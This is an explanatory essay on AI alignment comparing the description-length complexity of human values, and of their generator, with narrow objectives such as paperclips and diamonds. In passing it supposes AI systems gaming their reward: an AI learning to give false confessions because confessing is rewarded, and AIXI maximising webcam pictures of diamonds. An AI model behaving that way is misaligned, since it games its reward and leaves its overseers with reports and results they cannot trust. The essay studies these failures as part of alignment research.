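# How complex human values are compared with other objectives, and what that means for learning and preserving them

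## What is being compared when human values are called complex?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that pursues the aims its makers intend. One of the field's oldest arguments starts from the complexity of human values, meaning the things that adults raised in a culture care about for their own sake. According to this argument, people value a great many things, and a machine has none of these values until somebody puts them in, so a powerful AI will probably end up with different goals.

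The argument is incomplete without something to compare human values with. A machine also has to be given the objective of making paperclips, the field's stock example of a narrow objective. A narrow objective is a consequentialist one, meaning it ranks actions by their outcomes, but it counts only one kind of outcome. If complexity is what makes human values hard to instil, they must be more complex than the objectives an AI might acquire instead, and by enough to matter. For example, is "care about what humans care about" a longer instruction than "make paperclips"?

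In English, the instruction about human values is four words longer than the one about paperclips. That doesn't show which objective is more complex, because English speakers already know what people and paperclips are. A machine that had only a programming language would need to be told what a human or a paperclip is, which would make both instructions much longer. The comparison therefore depends partly on who receives the instructions, and the mathematics of description length offers a precise way to account for this.

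### Description length

The description length of an object x, written K(x) and also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. For example, a program for the 32-character string that repeats "ab" sixteen times has to contain little more than the pair and the number 16. If a string is instead 32 lowercase letters and digits drawn at random, the shortest program for it will almost certainly have to contain the string itself, which takes about 165 bits.

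Relative complexity, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) defines both description length and relative complexity, and notes that x and y can be datasets, programs or models. Suppose chapter 7 of a novel takes 100,000 bits to describe from scratch. A program that is given the whole novel needs only a few dozen bits, because it only has to print chapter 7. The same measures apply to an objective once someone writes it as a function that takes in an outcome and returns a score. Its description length is the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

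K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a number c such that the description lengths of any object in the two languages differ by at most c. This is because a program in one language can be run in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, and c is the length of that interpreter. The constant is negligible for very large objects, but it may account for most of the difference between two objectives, since changing the language can move the gap between human values and paperclips by as much as 2c. An interpreter for a language with built-in words for "person", "promise" and "fair" would be very long, and anyone who chooses such a language has supplied much of y without counting its length.

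No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. Somebody could wrap it in a short loop that runs through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose K exceeds two million bits. The combined program would be barely longer than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program under two million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Upper bounds on K are easy to get, because any compressed file together with its decompressor supplies one. But no formal proof can show that a particular string's K exceeds a certain threshold. A philosopher who thinks human values are simple could therefore win the debate by producing the short program, if other people recognised their values in it, but nobody can prove in the same way that human values are complex, so the case for complexity has to rest on indirect evidence.

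K also doesn't depend on how long a program runs. A short program containing the rules of chess and an instruction to search every continuation would pick perfect moves, but no physical computer could finish running it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, had to move within minutes, and it scored positions with a function that had about 8,000 parts. A limit on computing time can rule out the shortest description and leave only much longer ones.

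### Yudkowsky's thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to shape the argument, and published its main pieces as essays between 2007 and 2011. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (November 2007), he wrote that evolution had a single criterion, the spread of genes, yet this splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". A month later, in *Fake Utility Functions*, he applied this to AI, arguing that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity and that nobody should expect to compress them into a simple utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), any more than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits. In January 2009, he added the claim that values are fragile. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), an academic version of the argument, recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them.

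The fullest statement is *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment. The forum LessWrong carries the same text, which Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in April 2016. *Complexity of value* claims that if an AI has to be complete when its builders finish it, and can't observe humans after that, its preferences must contain a large amount of information for it to do acceptable things.

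The first piece of evidence is a list by the moral philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, justice in who gets what, achievement, freedom, peace, novelty and a good reputation. One could try to shorten the list by treating some items as means to others, for example by supposing that people want freedom because it makes them happy. Arbital suggests testing such a reduction by looking for a better means to the same end. An agent that cared only about happiness might well promote freedom if it had little power, since a little more freedom often makes people a little happier. With great power, it could produce more happiness in other ways, such as by creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Most people find that outcome appalling, which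 suggests that they also value freedom for its own sake.

The list suggests that human values are complex but doesn't establish it, because a short description could generate a long list. Arbital concedes that settling the question requires a worked-out view of what makes something valuable, so its entry breaks the thesis into separate propositions.

*Intrinsic complexity* is the claim that human values consist of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Arbital illustrates this with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, in which no answer lets the AI work out the next one. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a perfect simulation. The teacher objects that relationships ought to be real,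 and the AI asks what a good relationship is.

Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same brains later worked out general relativity, presumably because a compact method (prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence) works for all of these problems. Yudkowsky claims that value, unlike factual reasoning, has no such core, so an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may go wrong on a fourth. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) accepts that human values are complex but argues that an agent with those values could still bring about a simple future.

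*Incompressibility* adds that attempts to reduce human values to an elegant principle fail, as Jeremy Bentham's reduction to pleasure did, and that no simple instruction with some other content will happen to produce good outcomes either. The second claim is needed because a simple goal could in principle describe human values poorly and still lead to good outcomes. Arbital supports these claims with a counting argument that most strings of 1000 bytes have no short description and that fewer than 1 in 1024 will compress even to 990 bytes. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the proportion is actually below one in 2^79, far smaller than Arbital's figure.

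The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings drawn at random, and human values didn't arise that way. Photographs, novels and tax tables all compress well because the processes that produced them left regularities. Failed attempts to reduce human values to a simple function are also evidence of complexity, but weak evidence, because philosophers have tried only a few of the enormous number of functions simple enough to write by hand.

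*Fragility* concerns what happens when the specification is slightly wrong. Suppose that 1000 bytes specify worthwhile happiness exactly, and an AI receives 950 of them. Arbital claims that the AI may achieve none of the possible value, rather than 95 percent of it. The missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious and have the experience. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a friend's ten-digit telephone number with one digit wrong, which does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the friend.

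The telephone number also shows that fragility and complexity are different properties. Its ten digits contain only about 33 bits, which is very simple, yet one wrong digit stops the call from reaching the right person. A photograph may contain millions of bits and still be recognizable after losing thousands of pixels. So evidence that human values are complex is not, by itself, evidence that small errors in them are disastrous.

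Arbital also gives a condition under which the whole thesis would count as true, and it differs from Kolmogorov complexity in several ways. There must be no reliably knowable way, using practicable and acceptable methods of AI development, to specify the AI's "object-level" preferences simply and still obtain enough of the possible value. Object-level preferences are directly about what the world should be like. The claim does not cover rules for finding out what people want, and an earlier wording on the LessWrong Wiki gives two examples of such rules, learning from labelled examples and modelling humans to discover their wishes. A short program that exists but that nobody could identify would not refute the thesis, because the simple specification must be knowable.

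The phrase "practicable and acceptable" makes computing time relevant. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine of only 100 states that re-runs evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turns out roughly like humanity. If such a machine existed, K of human values would be tiny. Yudkowsky would still count his thesis as true, because the computation would be impossibly large and would involve making and destroying vast numbers of minds. His thesis is therefore about the specifications that human engineers could find and use, and K is a suitable proxy for their complexity only if computing time is limited.

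A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that the exact degree of complexity makes much practical difference. Even if every human wanted nothing except diamonds, the commenter wrote, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one formal definition of that wish. The reply was that complexity matters in practice because it also affects whether everyday requests have simple, safe specifications. If "paint all the cars pink" had a simple specification that did not result in galaxies full of pink cars, much of the problem would go away, even with humanity's ultimate aims undecided.

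### Values and their generator

The process that produces human values may be much simpler than the values themselves. The alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguishes human values from their generator, the innate drives and learning process that produce them from a life's experience. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the values are not algorithmically simple, but he thinks the generator could be, because everything else that shapes the values comes from the environment.

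A short process can have a product with no short description if its input contains enough information. A program that counts how often each word follows each other word takes only a few lines. Run on a national library, it produces a table with many millions of entries. The information in that table came from the books, and no short program could print it without them. A program that prints a million digits of pi is just as short but takes no input, so its output is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, even though the digits look random. Human values produced by a short process would therefore be complex only if experience supplied a lot of information that the process lacks.

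Write V for a person's values, G for the generator and E for the experience that shaped them. Since running G on E yields V,

K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + c

K(V|E) ≤ K(G) + c

where c is the small cost of the instruction to run one on the other. The first line lets V be as complex as one likes while G stays short, provided that E is rich. The second implies that somebody who already has the experience needs at most the generator to recover the values. Elmoznino and colleagues use a similar decomposition for data in general: for a large enough dataset D from a process p, K(D) = K(p) + K(D|p), the length of the process plus the bits which the process leaves unexplained. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns K(V) and Wentworth's conjecture concerns K(G), so both can be true.

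The generator differs from evolution's criterion, reproductive success. That criterion is simple to state, but evolution did not give anyone a desire for it. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, evolution built brains that found certain things rewarding (fat and sugar, sex, allies, status, discovering things) because those things went together with reproduction in ancestral environments. The brains then learned how to get more of them. The drives contain whatever information those environments supplied over millions of years, so that information has to count towards the length of G.

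If IBM had lost the 8,000 parts of Deep Blue's scoring function, its engineers could have rebuilt an equally good set from the aim of winning at chess. A new set would have satisfied them because they cared about winning and had no attachment to the parts. Human values may also be ways of carrying out some brief underlying aim, but people are attached to the values themselves. Someone who learns that affection evolved because it spread genes does not usually conclude that spreading genes was what mattered all along, and an AI with that aim would not be doing what people want.

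The boundary between the generator and experience is less sharp than the notation makes it look. People in the Stone Age presumably had much the same innate drives as people today but grew up with different values. On Wentworth's division, that difference belongs to E, along with language, custom and upbringing. He therefore claims only that if someone worked out the generator and fed an AI data similar to what human beings receive, the AI should be able to reconstruct human values to within the variation found among people from similar surroundings. Nobody has yet worked out the generator, and it is an open question how similar the data would have to be.

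### Three different comparisons

The claim that "human values are more complex than paperclips" can mean several things, and people often wrongly treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Here, P stands for the paperclip objective and W for a world model, the part of an AI system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen.

One reading compares K(V), the complexity of human values, with K(P), the complexity of a narrow objective, for a machine that starts with nothing. This is the programmer's situation in the essays of 2007. Arbital makes this comparison explicitly, using diamonds instead of paperclips, and grants that if an AI with the right values were barely more complex than one that maximises diamonds, a good AI might not be especially hard to build. A large gap would be a reason to doubt that people can write human values out by hand. It matters much less for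 a system that learns from data, because such a system does not start with nothing.

Another reading compares K(G) with K(P). The gap could be far smaller, which is why Wentworth's distinction matters here. But a paperclip objective can be used as soon as it is written down, whereas a generator produces no values until it is given a life's experience. A fair comparison therefore includes the information needed to supply that experience. If the experience must be specified from scratch, this adds K(E) and most of the reduction in the gap disappears. If recordings of human lives are available, it may add only the information needed to specify which ones to use.

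The remaining comparison is between either V or G and P, for a system that already has a world model. An AI that predicts a world with people and offices in it must represent a good deal about what people want and what paperclips are. It still lacks a pointer, the extra information that picks out one concept in the model as the thing to pursue. The relevant quantities are now K(V|W) and K(P|W), and knowing K(V) and K(P) isn't enough to tell which of these is larger. In the earlier examples, describing chapter 7 from scratch takes 100,000 bits and describing the random string takes about 165. For a program that already holds the novel, the order reverses, because the chapter number takes a few dozen bits and the random string still takes 165.

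A commenter under *Fake Utility Functions* made this point against Yudkowsky, writing that "absolute complexity is not relative complexity". On this view, a machine that can understand instructions needs only the goal of interpreting them correctly, and can learn about morality as the need arises. The same thread contains the reply that an AI can understand something without being motivated to act on it. That is true, but it places the difficulty in attaching a goal to a concept rather than in the length of human values, and an AI built to make paperclips also needs a goal attached to a concept.

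A world model can also change whether the values (V) or their generator (G) are shorter to specify. Without one, G may be much shorter than V. But people talk and write about what they want all the time, while neuroscientists are still working out the drives and learning rules that made them want it. A model built from what people say and do could therefore represent human values quite well and their generator hardly at all, in which case V might be shorter to specify than G.

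## How large is the generator of human values?

Estimates of how much information it takes to specify human values, or the process that produces them, range from about a kilobyte to a terabyte, a factor of a billion. Much of this range is due to people estimating different things. The size of the human genome is the only figure based on a physical measurement, and it limits how much information a newborn can inherit through DNA.

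### The genome as an upper limit

DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits. The human genome contains about 3 billion letters, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) rounds this up to 1 gigabyte, about an hour of streaming video. Most cells have two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little to the description length.

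Natural selection seems to maintain only about a tenth of these letters, while the rest change over generations with no noticeable effect. That leaves roughly 75 megabytes for the whole organism. The same 25,000 or so genes build kidneys, bones and an immune system as well as a brain, and many of them work in several organs at once, so we can't isolate the brain's share. Still, 75 megabytes is a generous upper limit on that share, and the innate drives are only part of what the brain inherits.

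Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment, used the genome to argue that the description length of human values has a clear upper bound. A powerful enough computer could use the genome to simulate whole societies of people atom by atom and study what they want. It would also need the table that translates DNA into protein, some facts about Earth's climate and chemistry, and the genomes of enough crops to feed the simulated people. Dearnaley puts the total at around 10 gigabytes. The bound holds only if computing time is practically unlimited, and he says it leaves out whatever history and society contribute.

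Some people object that DNA is more like a seed than a blueprint, and that the organism that grows from it is far more complex. One reply uses Minecraft, a computer game that generates an enormous landscape from a short number, also called a seed. Suppose a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, and describing it takes 100 bits. Only about one seed in 2^100 puts it there, so the player has to search through about that many, and choosing the right one supplies the 100 bits. The generating program is complicated, but its complexity doesn't make the player's arrangement more likely.

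The same goes for biology. Although protein folding is very hard to simulate, random DNA still produces useless proteins. If a brain contains a connection that makes a starving animal burn less energy on heat, rather than one that gives it goosebumps, some of the DNA must account for the difference. Chance events in the womb add bits to the description of any one brain without adding design.

The bound depends on the machinery that reads the DNA. Lizard DNA in a human egg, for example, would presumably not grow into a lizard. The genome limits the generator's description length only if the chemistry of a human cell is already given, and a description from scratch has to include that chemistry. One participant in the debate guessed that this would add no more than 10 megabytes of code, but nobody has written the code.

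### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Some animals could inherit a complete wiring diagram of their nervous system, but humans could not. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. For the human brain, Zador assumes 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a list of all 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold, even if every letter of it described the brain.

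Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, adds that the genome must encode both a person's innate expectations and their learning mechanisms.

A wiring rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size, but a brain wired that way wouldn't do much. Whether short rules can produce a network that does something useful before it has learned anything is less obvious. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, using pairs of artificial neural networks. The p-network performs a task. The g-network, which is much smaller, represents the genome. It takes in the labels of two neurons in the p-network and outputs the strength of the connection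 between them.

The researchers briefly trained the p-network on its task, trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and replaced the p-network's connections with the g-network's approximation. They then repeated the cycle (500 times for a network that recognizes handwritten digits). Finally, they measured how well a newly generated p-network performed without further training.

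The digit-reading network had 636,010 parameters. A set of g-networks with 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, generated a version that read 94 percent of digits correctly before any training, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained network and 10 percent for guessing. With 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, the untrained score was 79 percent. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, the score fell to the level of guessing, so the g-networks had captured where each connection belongs as well as the general spread of connection strengths. On small colour photographs of things such as cats and airplanes, a network generated at 92-fold compression scored 76 percent out of a possible 89.

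The method also worked for networks that learn from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to the trained network's up to about 3,500-fold compression. HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run as fast as it can, was more demanding, and the main result there used only 4.9-fold compression. Uncompressed networks often scored well in odd ways, such as by tumbling along on the animal's head or sliding on its back. The compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

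Inheritance through a g-network didn't always help. A network that had inherited the ability to read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections. A network that had inherited its connections from the photograph task learned to read house numbers much faster than a random one, but it learned more slowly when it inherited only the last two layers.

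*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to networks that have to keep track of a string of bits. The networks grow by adding copies of a module, and a longer string needs more copies. With modules of 80 neurons, a network for a 40-bit string has about 243,000 links between modules. The g-network that generated those links stayed almost the same size as the string got longer.

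So a working network can come from far fewer numbers than it has connections. But the compression in these experiments ranged from about 5-fold to 3,500-fold, depending on the task, so there is no standard rate to apply to the brain, and even the highest is well below 600,000-fold. More importantly for the question of values, the networks inherited skills rather than values. The researchers had already decided what counted as a good score, and the g-networks did not have to encode it.

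### Guesses about the drives themselves

John Wentworth, who proposed that the generator might be simple, guesses that the information specific to human values that must be innate amounts to fewer than 1,000 things about as complex as a very fuzzy face detector, and probably fewer than 100. A face detector is a sensible unit because primates probably inherit something like it. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. In the digit experiments, a digit reader that was right 79 percent of the time needed 613 parameters, or about 2.5 kilobytes at 32 bits each. If a fuzzy face detector needs about as much, Wentworth's upper limit is roughly 2.5 megabytes, and his best guess is below 250 kilobytes.

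Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, gives a smaller figure. He supposes that the brain's innate reward function, the rule that makes eating feel good and touching a hot stove feel bad, would take dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program). In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains logic specified by the genes. The reward function belongs to the steering subsystem. Elsewhere he estimates that the learning subsystem takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume.

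He has also given a figure of a few thousand lines for the whole hypothalamus, with low confidence. The two figures are compatible, since the hypothalamus also controls body temperature, growth, the kidneys and many other things that people wouldn't count as values. Given the anatomy, a few thousand lines seems a reasonable order of magnitude. Larry Swanson's team divided the mammalian hypothalamus into 65 regions on each side and found 7,982 connections between regions out of a possible 16,770. Recording which of the possible connections exist takes about 2 kilobytes, and specifying what the different groups of cells in each region respond to would take considerably more.

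At 50 bytes a line, Byrnes's reward function would be between 1 and 50 kilobytes. That is probably too low as a description length, because pseudocode relies on words it doesn't define. In one of his examples, a line raises an animal's pain tolerance if it is about to starve to death, but some other circuit has to detect that it is starving. Undefined words shorten the pseudocode in the same way that convenient built-in words shorten a program, which makes lines of pseudocode hard to compare with letters of DNA.

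Dearnaley's own estimate, 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, is of how much information about people one would have to give an AI of roughly human ability, or slightly above, before it would be reasonable to trust it with a job like curing cancer. He bases the low end on people who already look after others. A zookeeper might need ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and another ten on veterinary medicine, which is about 100 megabytes. He reaches a similar total for parents, reasoning that a handful of good books, perhaps 10 megabytes, makes a noticeable difference to how well they do. For the high end, he imagines a hundred such books on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to ecology, which comes to 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with plenty of illustrations.

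Dearnaley also lets the AI consult a large language model, and he doesn't count the information in it. His estimate is therefore of complexity relative to what the model already contains. Its upper end may be much too high, because an AI that can already look things up could use a reading list in place of most of the books. Participants in another discussion considered how long a guide would need to be for alien zookeepers who already understand the biochemistry of life on Earth and only have to keep most of their humans alive. One thought a textbook or a long chapter would be enough, and another estimated kilobytes to megabytes.

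| Estimate | Approximate size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 750 MB | Everything a person inherits through DNA, given the cell's chemistry |
| Part of the genome that selection maintains | 75 MB | The same, without the letters that seem to do nothing |
| Wentworth | under 2.5 MB, probably under 250 KB | Innate information specific to human values |
| Byrnes, reward function | 1 to 50 KB | Innate rewards, in pseudocode with undefined words |
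| Byrnes, hypothalamus | 100 to 250 KB | All the logic of the hypothalamus, in the same pseudocode |
| Dearnaley | 100 MB to 1 TB | What an AI with a language model needs to know to look after people |

Dearnaley's range doesn't contradict the others, because it measures the knowledge needed to treat people well, including a great deal of medicine that no newborn knows. Wentworth and Byrnes estimate the size of the generator itself. Their estimates fit easily within the limit set by the genome, but this is weak evidence for them, since a figure a hundred times larger than Wentworth's best guess would also fit.

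### Can genes refer to things that people learn?

One argument for a simple generator starts from a problem in AI. Before training, developers who want an AI to value trees can't write a reward function that counts the trees in its world model, because the world model doesn't exist yet. Nor can they predict where in the network the concept of a tree will end up or what form it will take. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome has the same limitation. People learn the concept of death, and it has no fixed place in the brain to which genes could connect a circuit beforehand. Turner infers that genes can't directly make people afraid of death or detect that somebody is thinking about cheating on a partner.

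Genes can make use of the senses because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place. This makes possible an innate detector for cute faces and an innate reward that depends on it. Turner doubts that genes can use the concept of a person in the same way, even if it usually ends up in roughly the same place in the brain. He argues that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit aimed at the usual place would miss. Blind people still care about others, so such a circuit can't be an important reason why people care. In his last revision, he gave a 3 percent chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind.

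Critics replied that evolution has solved this problem many times. One said that genes specify a crude stand-in that responds in roughly the right circumstances at a particular stage of development, and that a learned concept matching it then takes over. In imprinting, for example, a duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and soon learns to recognize her in particular. Another critic pointed out that animals were regulating their bodies long before they had large brains, so genes can attach goals to internal signals such as hunger and leave the brain to learn which things are food. Turner accepted much of this, but he did not see how internal signals would make love for one's family easier to explain.

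Fear of snakes shows how little might have to be innate. Shuvaev and colleagues count it among the abilities that monkeys have soon after birth. On a rival account, the visual system gives extra attention to snake-like shapes, which makes an animal more likely to learn to fear snakes, but the fear system itself has no bias towards them. This attention bias takes much less information to encode than a fear of snakes.

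Genes can also encode elaborate behaviour. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows, and mice reared by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. This suggests that inherited circuits are not always crude, although digging may need only sensory and motor signals. Compassion and the sense of justice are harder to explain because they concern other people, whom a child has to learn to recognise. Byrnes calls this a "symbol grounding problem", and in his preprint he tries to explain how innate social drives get around it.

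Turner's argument doesn't give the generator's size in bytes, but it makes it less likely that the genome contains a long list of specific values. The critics' alternative, a set of stand-ins and bodily signals, would also be short. If the critics are right, however, the resulting values depend on the world containing the right things at the right time, such as a mother duck.

### Empowerment

Jacob Cannell goes further, proposing that a single short principle accounts for much of what people want. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he starts from the fact that reproduction lies far in the future for a newborn human, so a brain can't plan directly for it. A wide range of distant goals, though, have the same requirement in the meantime, which is the ability to influence what happens. Information theorists have defined this as follows:

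empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions an agent might take, S is the state of the world at some later time, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach only two squares from a dead end has 1 bit of empowerment, and one that can reach sixteen from the middle of a room has 4 bits.

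Simple artificial agents whose only goal is to maximise approximations of this quantity move to the centres of rooms, use keys and escape from predators. Cannell argues that human desires for power, knowledge, status and fun are forms of empowerment or means to it. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the empathy and love people feel for their families and allies, since creatures that valued only empowerment would never mate. He later agreed that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want. An agent that maximised long-term empowerment would never spend any of it, while people regularly spend money and time on things simply because they enjoy them.

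This is hard to test against human behaviour. A person may do something that increases empowerment because of an innate drive, because it has worked out well before, or because other people or some reasoning recommended it. Most people who avoid prison, for example, have never been there, so they didn't learn to avoid it from being imprisoned. Wanting money would look much the same in all of these cases, but only an innate drive would support Cannell's claim about what the genome contains.

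A full description of the principle is also longer than its formula. An early version measured an agent's control over its own observations, so an agent could score very well by standing in front of a mirror, where its actions change what it sees. Measuring control over the state of the world fixes this but leaves another problem. Some string of keystrokes would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to whoever typed it, so a naive calculation treats the money as already the agent's. Cannell's solution is to give the agent a realistic model of itself, so that it counts only actions it could work out how to take. A system that already has such a model needs little more than the formula, but a description that starts from nothing must also include the model.

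If Cannell is right, the generator needs fewer separate drives but still needs those for love and empathy, without which an agent would want power and knowledge and feel nothing for anyone. He thinks an AI could be safe without a detailed model of human values if it aimed to empower people and not itself. This proposal would replace human values with a simpler target, but it doesn't show that the values themselves are simple.

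### What experience adds

The description of an adult's values can be longer than any of these figures for the generator, because a learning process takes in information from outside, unlike Minecraft's landscape generator. Byrnes thinks that the reward function is short and that an adult's preferences contain at least millions of bits.

The brain certainly has room for experience to add to what the genome specifies. By Zador's figures, a list of an adult's neural connections is hundreds of thousands of times longer than the genome, and the difference has to come from repeated wiring rules, chance or experience. Most of what experience contributes, such as words, faces and the way to work, presumably has nothing to do with values, but nobody knows how much is related to them.

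Human genes have hardly changed since the Stone Age, so no estimate based on DNA can account for the difference between Stone Age values and modern ones. Surroundings affect even basic perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Researchers tested it in 16 societies in the 1960s. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, whereas San foragers in the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. Since experience can change how long a line looks, it probably changes values too.

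Experience may not all count equally. Values that turn up in nearly every culture, such as friendship and health, may depend on features common to nearly every childhood, and those features might take few bits to describe. The generator could then supply most of the information for these values, but it can't for the values on which cultures disagree.

### The AlphaZero exchange

People have disagreed about what a short generator would mean for AI. One commenter was optimistic, arguing that if a simple function of sensory input, together with culture, is enough to produce human values, then many other simple functions probably would be too. The commenter added that evolution seems to have found the right circuits easily, so an AI's reward function shouldn't need to be very precise either. On this view, people learn most of their kindness, and an AI that learns in a similar way could acquire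 it without having exactly the same drives as humans.

Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward function is about as simple as possible, giving +1 for checkmating the opponent, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw. After training, its evaluations of chess positions contain, in his estimate, millions of bits. Changing the reward function, for example by swapping the plus and minus signs, would have led to very different evaluations. Byrnes thinks people likewise have a fairly simple innate reward function and extremely complicated adult preferences, and that a newborn with a different reward function would grow into a very different adult. Getting the reward function right therefore matters a great deal, and he asked the commenter to write down the one an AI should have.

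The commenter agreed about the swapped signs but thought the example unrepresentative, because brains should be robust to changes less drastic than a complete reversal. The commenter also said the AI could learn the reward function from data. Its developers would prepare many examples of an AI behaving well even when the people around it behave badly, and train on them early, before the AI could deceive anyone. The commenter considered the data more important than the algorithm, and expected that even a sociopath would develop much better values if someone completely controlled their experiences.

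Byrnes doubted that this would work for a brain-like AI, because such a reward function depends on what the AI does and not on why it does it. If it rewards an AI for confessing to a plot, the AI will probably learn to confess whether or not there was one.

Byrnes is right that the optimistic conclusion doesn't follow. A function can be short even though most other functions of the same length produce something else. In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. Its reward function would be as short as AlphaZero's, but a program trained on it would evaluate almost every capture in the opposite way. Wentworth also estimates that the generator is small, but he believes that the vast majority of reward signals would not produce an aligned AI. It also isn't clear that evolution's search was easy. According to Zador, it took hundreds of millions of years and countless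 quadrillions of individuals.

But the commenter has a point about the example, because reversing the signs is the most damaging change possible to AlphaZero's reward function. If a draw were worth 0.1 instead of 0, the trained program would play for a draw somewhat more often and would otherwise play much the same way. Whether human-like drives tolerate small mistakes depends on which mistakes resemble the reversed signs and which resemble the change to the draw, and we can't learn that from chess.

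AlphaZero's complexity also comes from a different source than a person's. It learned by playing against itself, with no outside information except the rules. A short program could therefore reproduce its millions of bits by rerunning the training, so its preferences are simple in Kolmogorov's sense, like the digits of pi. A person's values also contain information from a particular upbringing, which rerunning the drives alone would not recover. The comparison supports Byrnes's claim that preferences depend on the reward function, but it doesn't show that the preferences have a long description.

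The experiments on genomic bottlenecks are relevant to this question but don't answer it. Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the links between modules and found that, when modules had fewer than 60 neurons, links generated by a g-network withstood the noise better than links trained directly. However, they added the noise to the finished network, and the task had agreed correct answers. To test the commenter's claim, researchers would have to make small changes to the reward function, train a new network each time, and measure how far its preferences had moved.

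## Are other consequentialist objectives simpler than human values?

The complexity of human values, or of whatever generates them, is hard to interpret without measuring other objectives in the same way. The usual comparisons are diamonds, paperclips, money, reproductive fitness and the AI's own reward signal.

### Diamonds

Among the alternatives to human values, maximizing diamond has the most exact definition. *Diamond maximizer* describes the open alignment problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if it ran on an impossibly large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The program scores a whole history of the universe by adding up the time each carbon atom spends bonded this way.

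Even this definition counts some carbon that isn't diamond. In each molecule of neopentane, a gas, the central carbon atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms, so a fifth of the carbon in the gas qualifies. This flaw is harmless because an AI maximising the count would still prefer real diamond, where nearly every atom qualifies. *Diamond maximizer* accepts any exact definition whose maximum people would recognise as diamond.

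Given the laws of physics, the definition of diamond might take a page of code. But the code has to run on the AI's own representation of the world, and Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two ways this can fail. (An ontology is the set of basic things that make up the world in a given model.) The programmers may not know what diamonds consist of, since quarks could be made of something more fundamental. Or they may know exactly what diamonds consist of but be unable to tell which parts of the AI's model represent them.

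AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has the latter problem. It considers every program that could be generating its sensory inputs and rewards. One of those programs might contain a simulation of the world accurate to the atom, but nobody would know the simulation's format. The only parts with a known meaning are the program's outputs, such as its predictions of what AIXI's webcam will show. Programmers could therefore make AIXI maximise pictures of diamonds, which it would do by putting a lot of pictures in front of the webcam.

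Suppose the programmers fix the format in advance. In an example from Arbital, they know about atoms but not nuclei, and they build an AI that can only consider universes of indivisible atoms. The AI represents each atom as a number (6 for carbon) followed by a list of its neighbours, so it can count diamond by looking for a 6 followed by exactly four 6s. When experiments reveal the nucleus, the simplest explanation the AI can consider is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it is unclear what that would lead it to do in ours.

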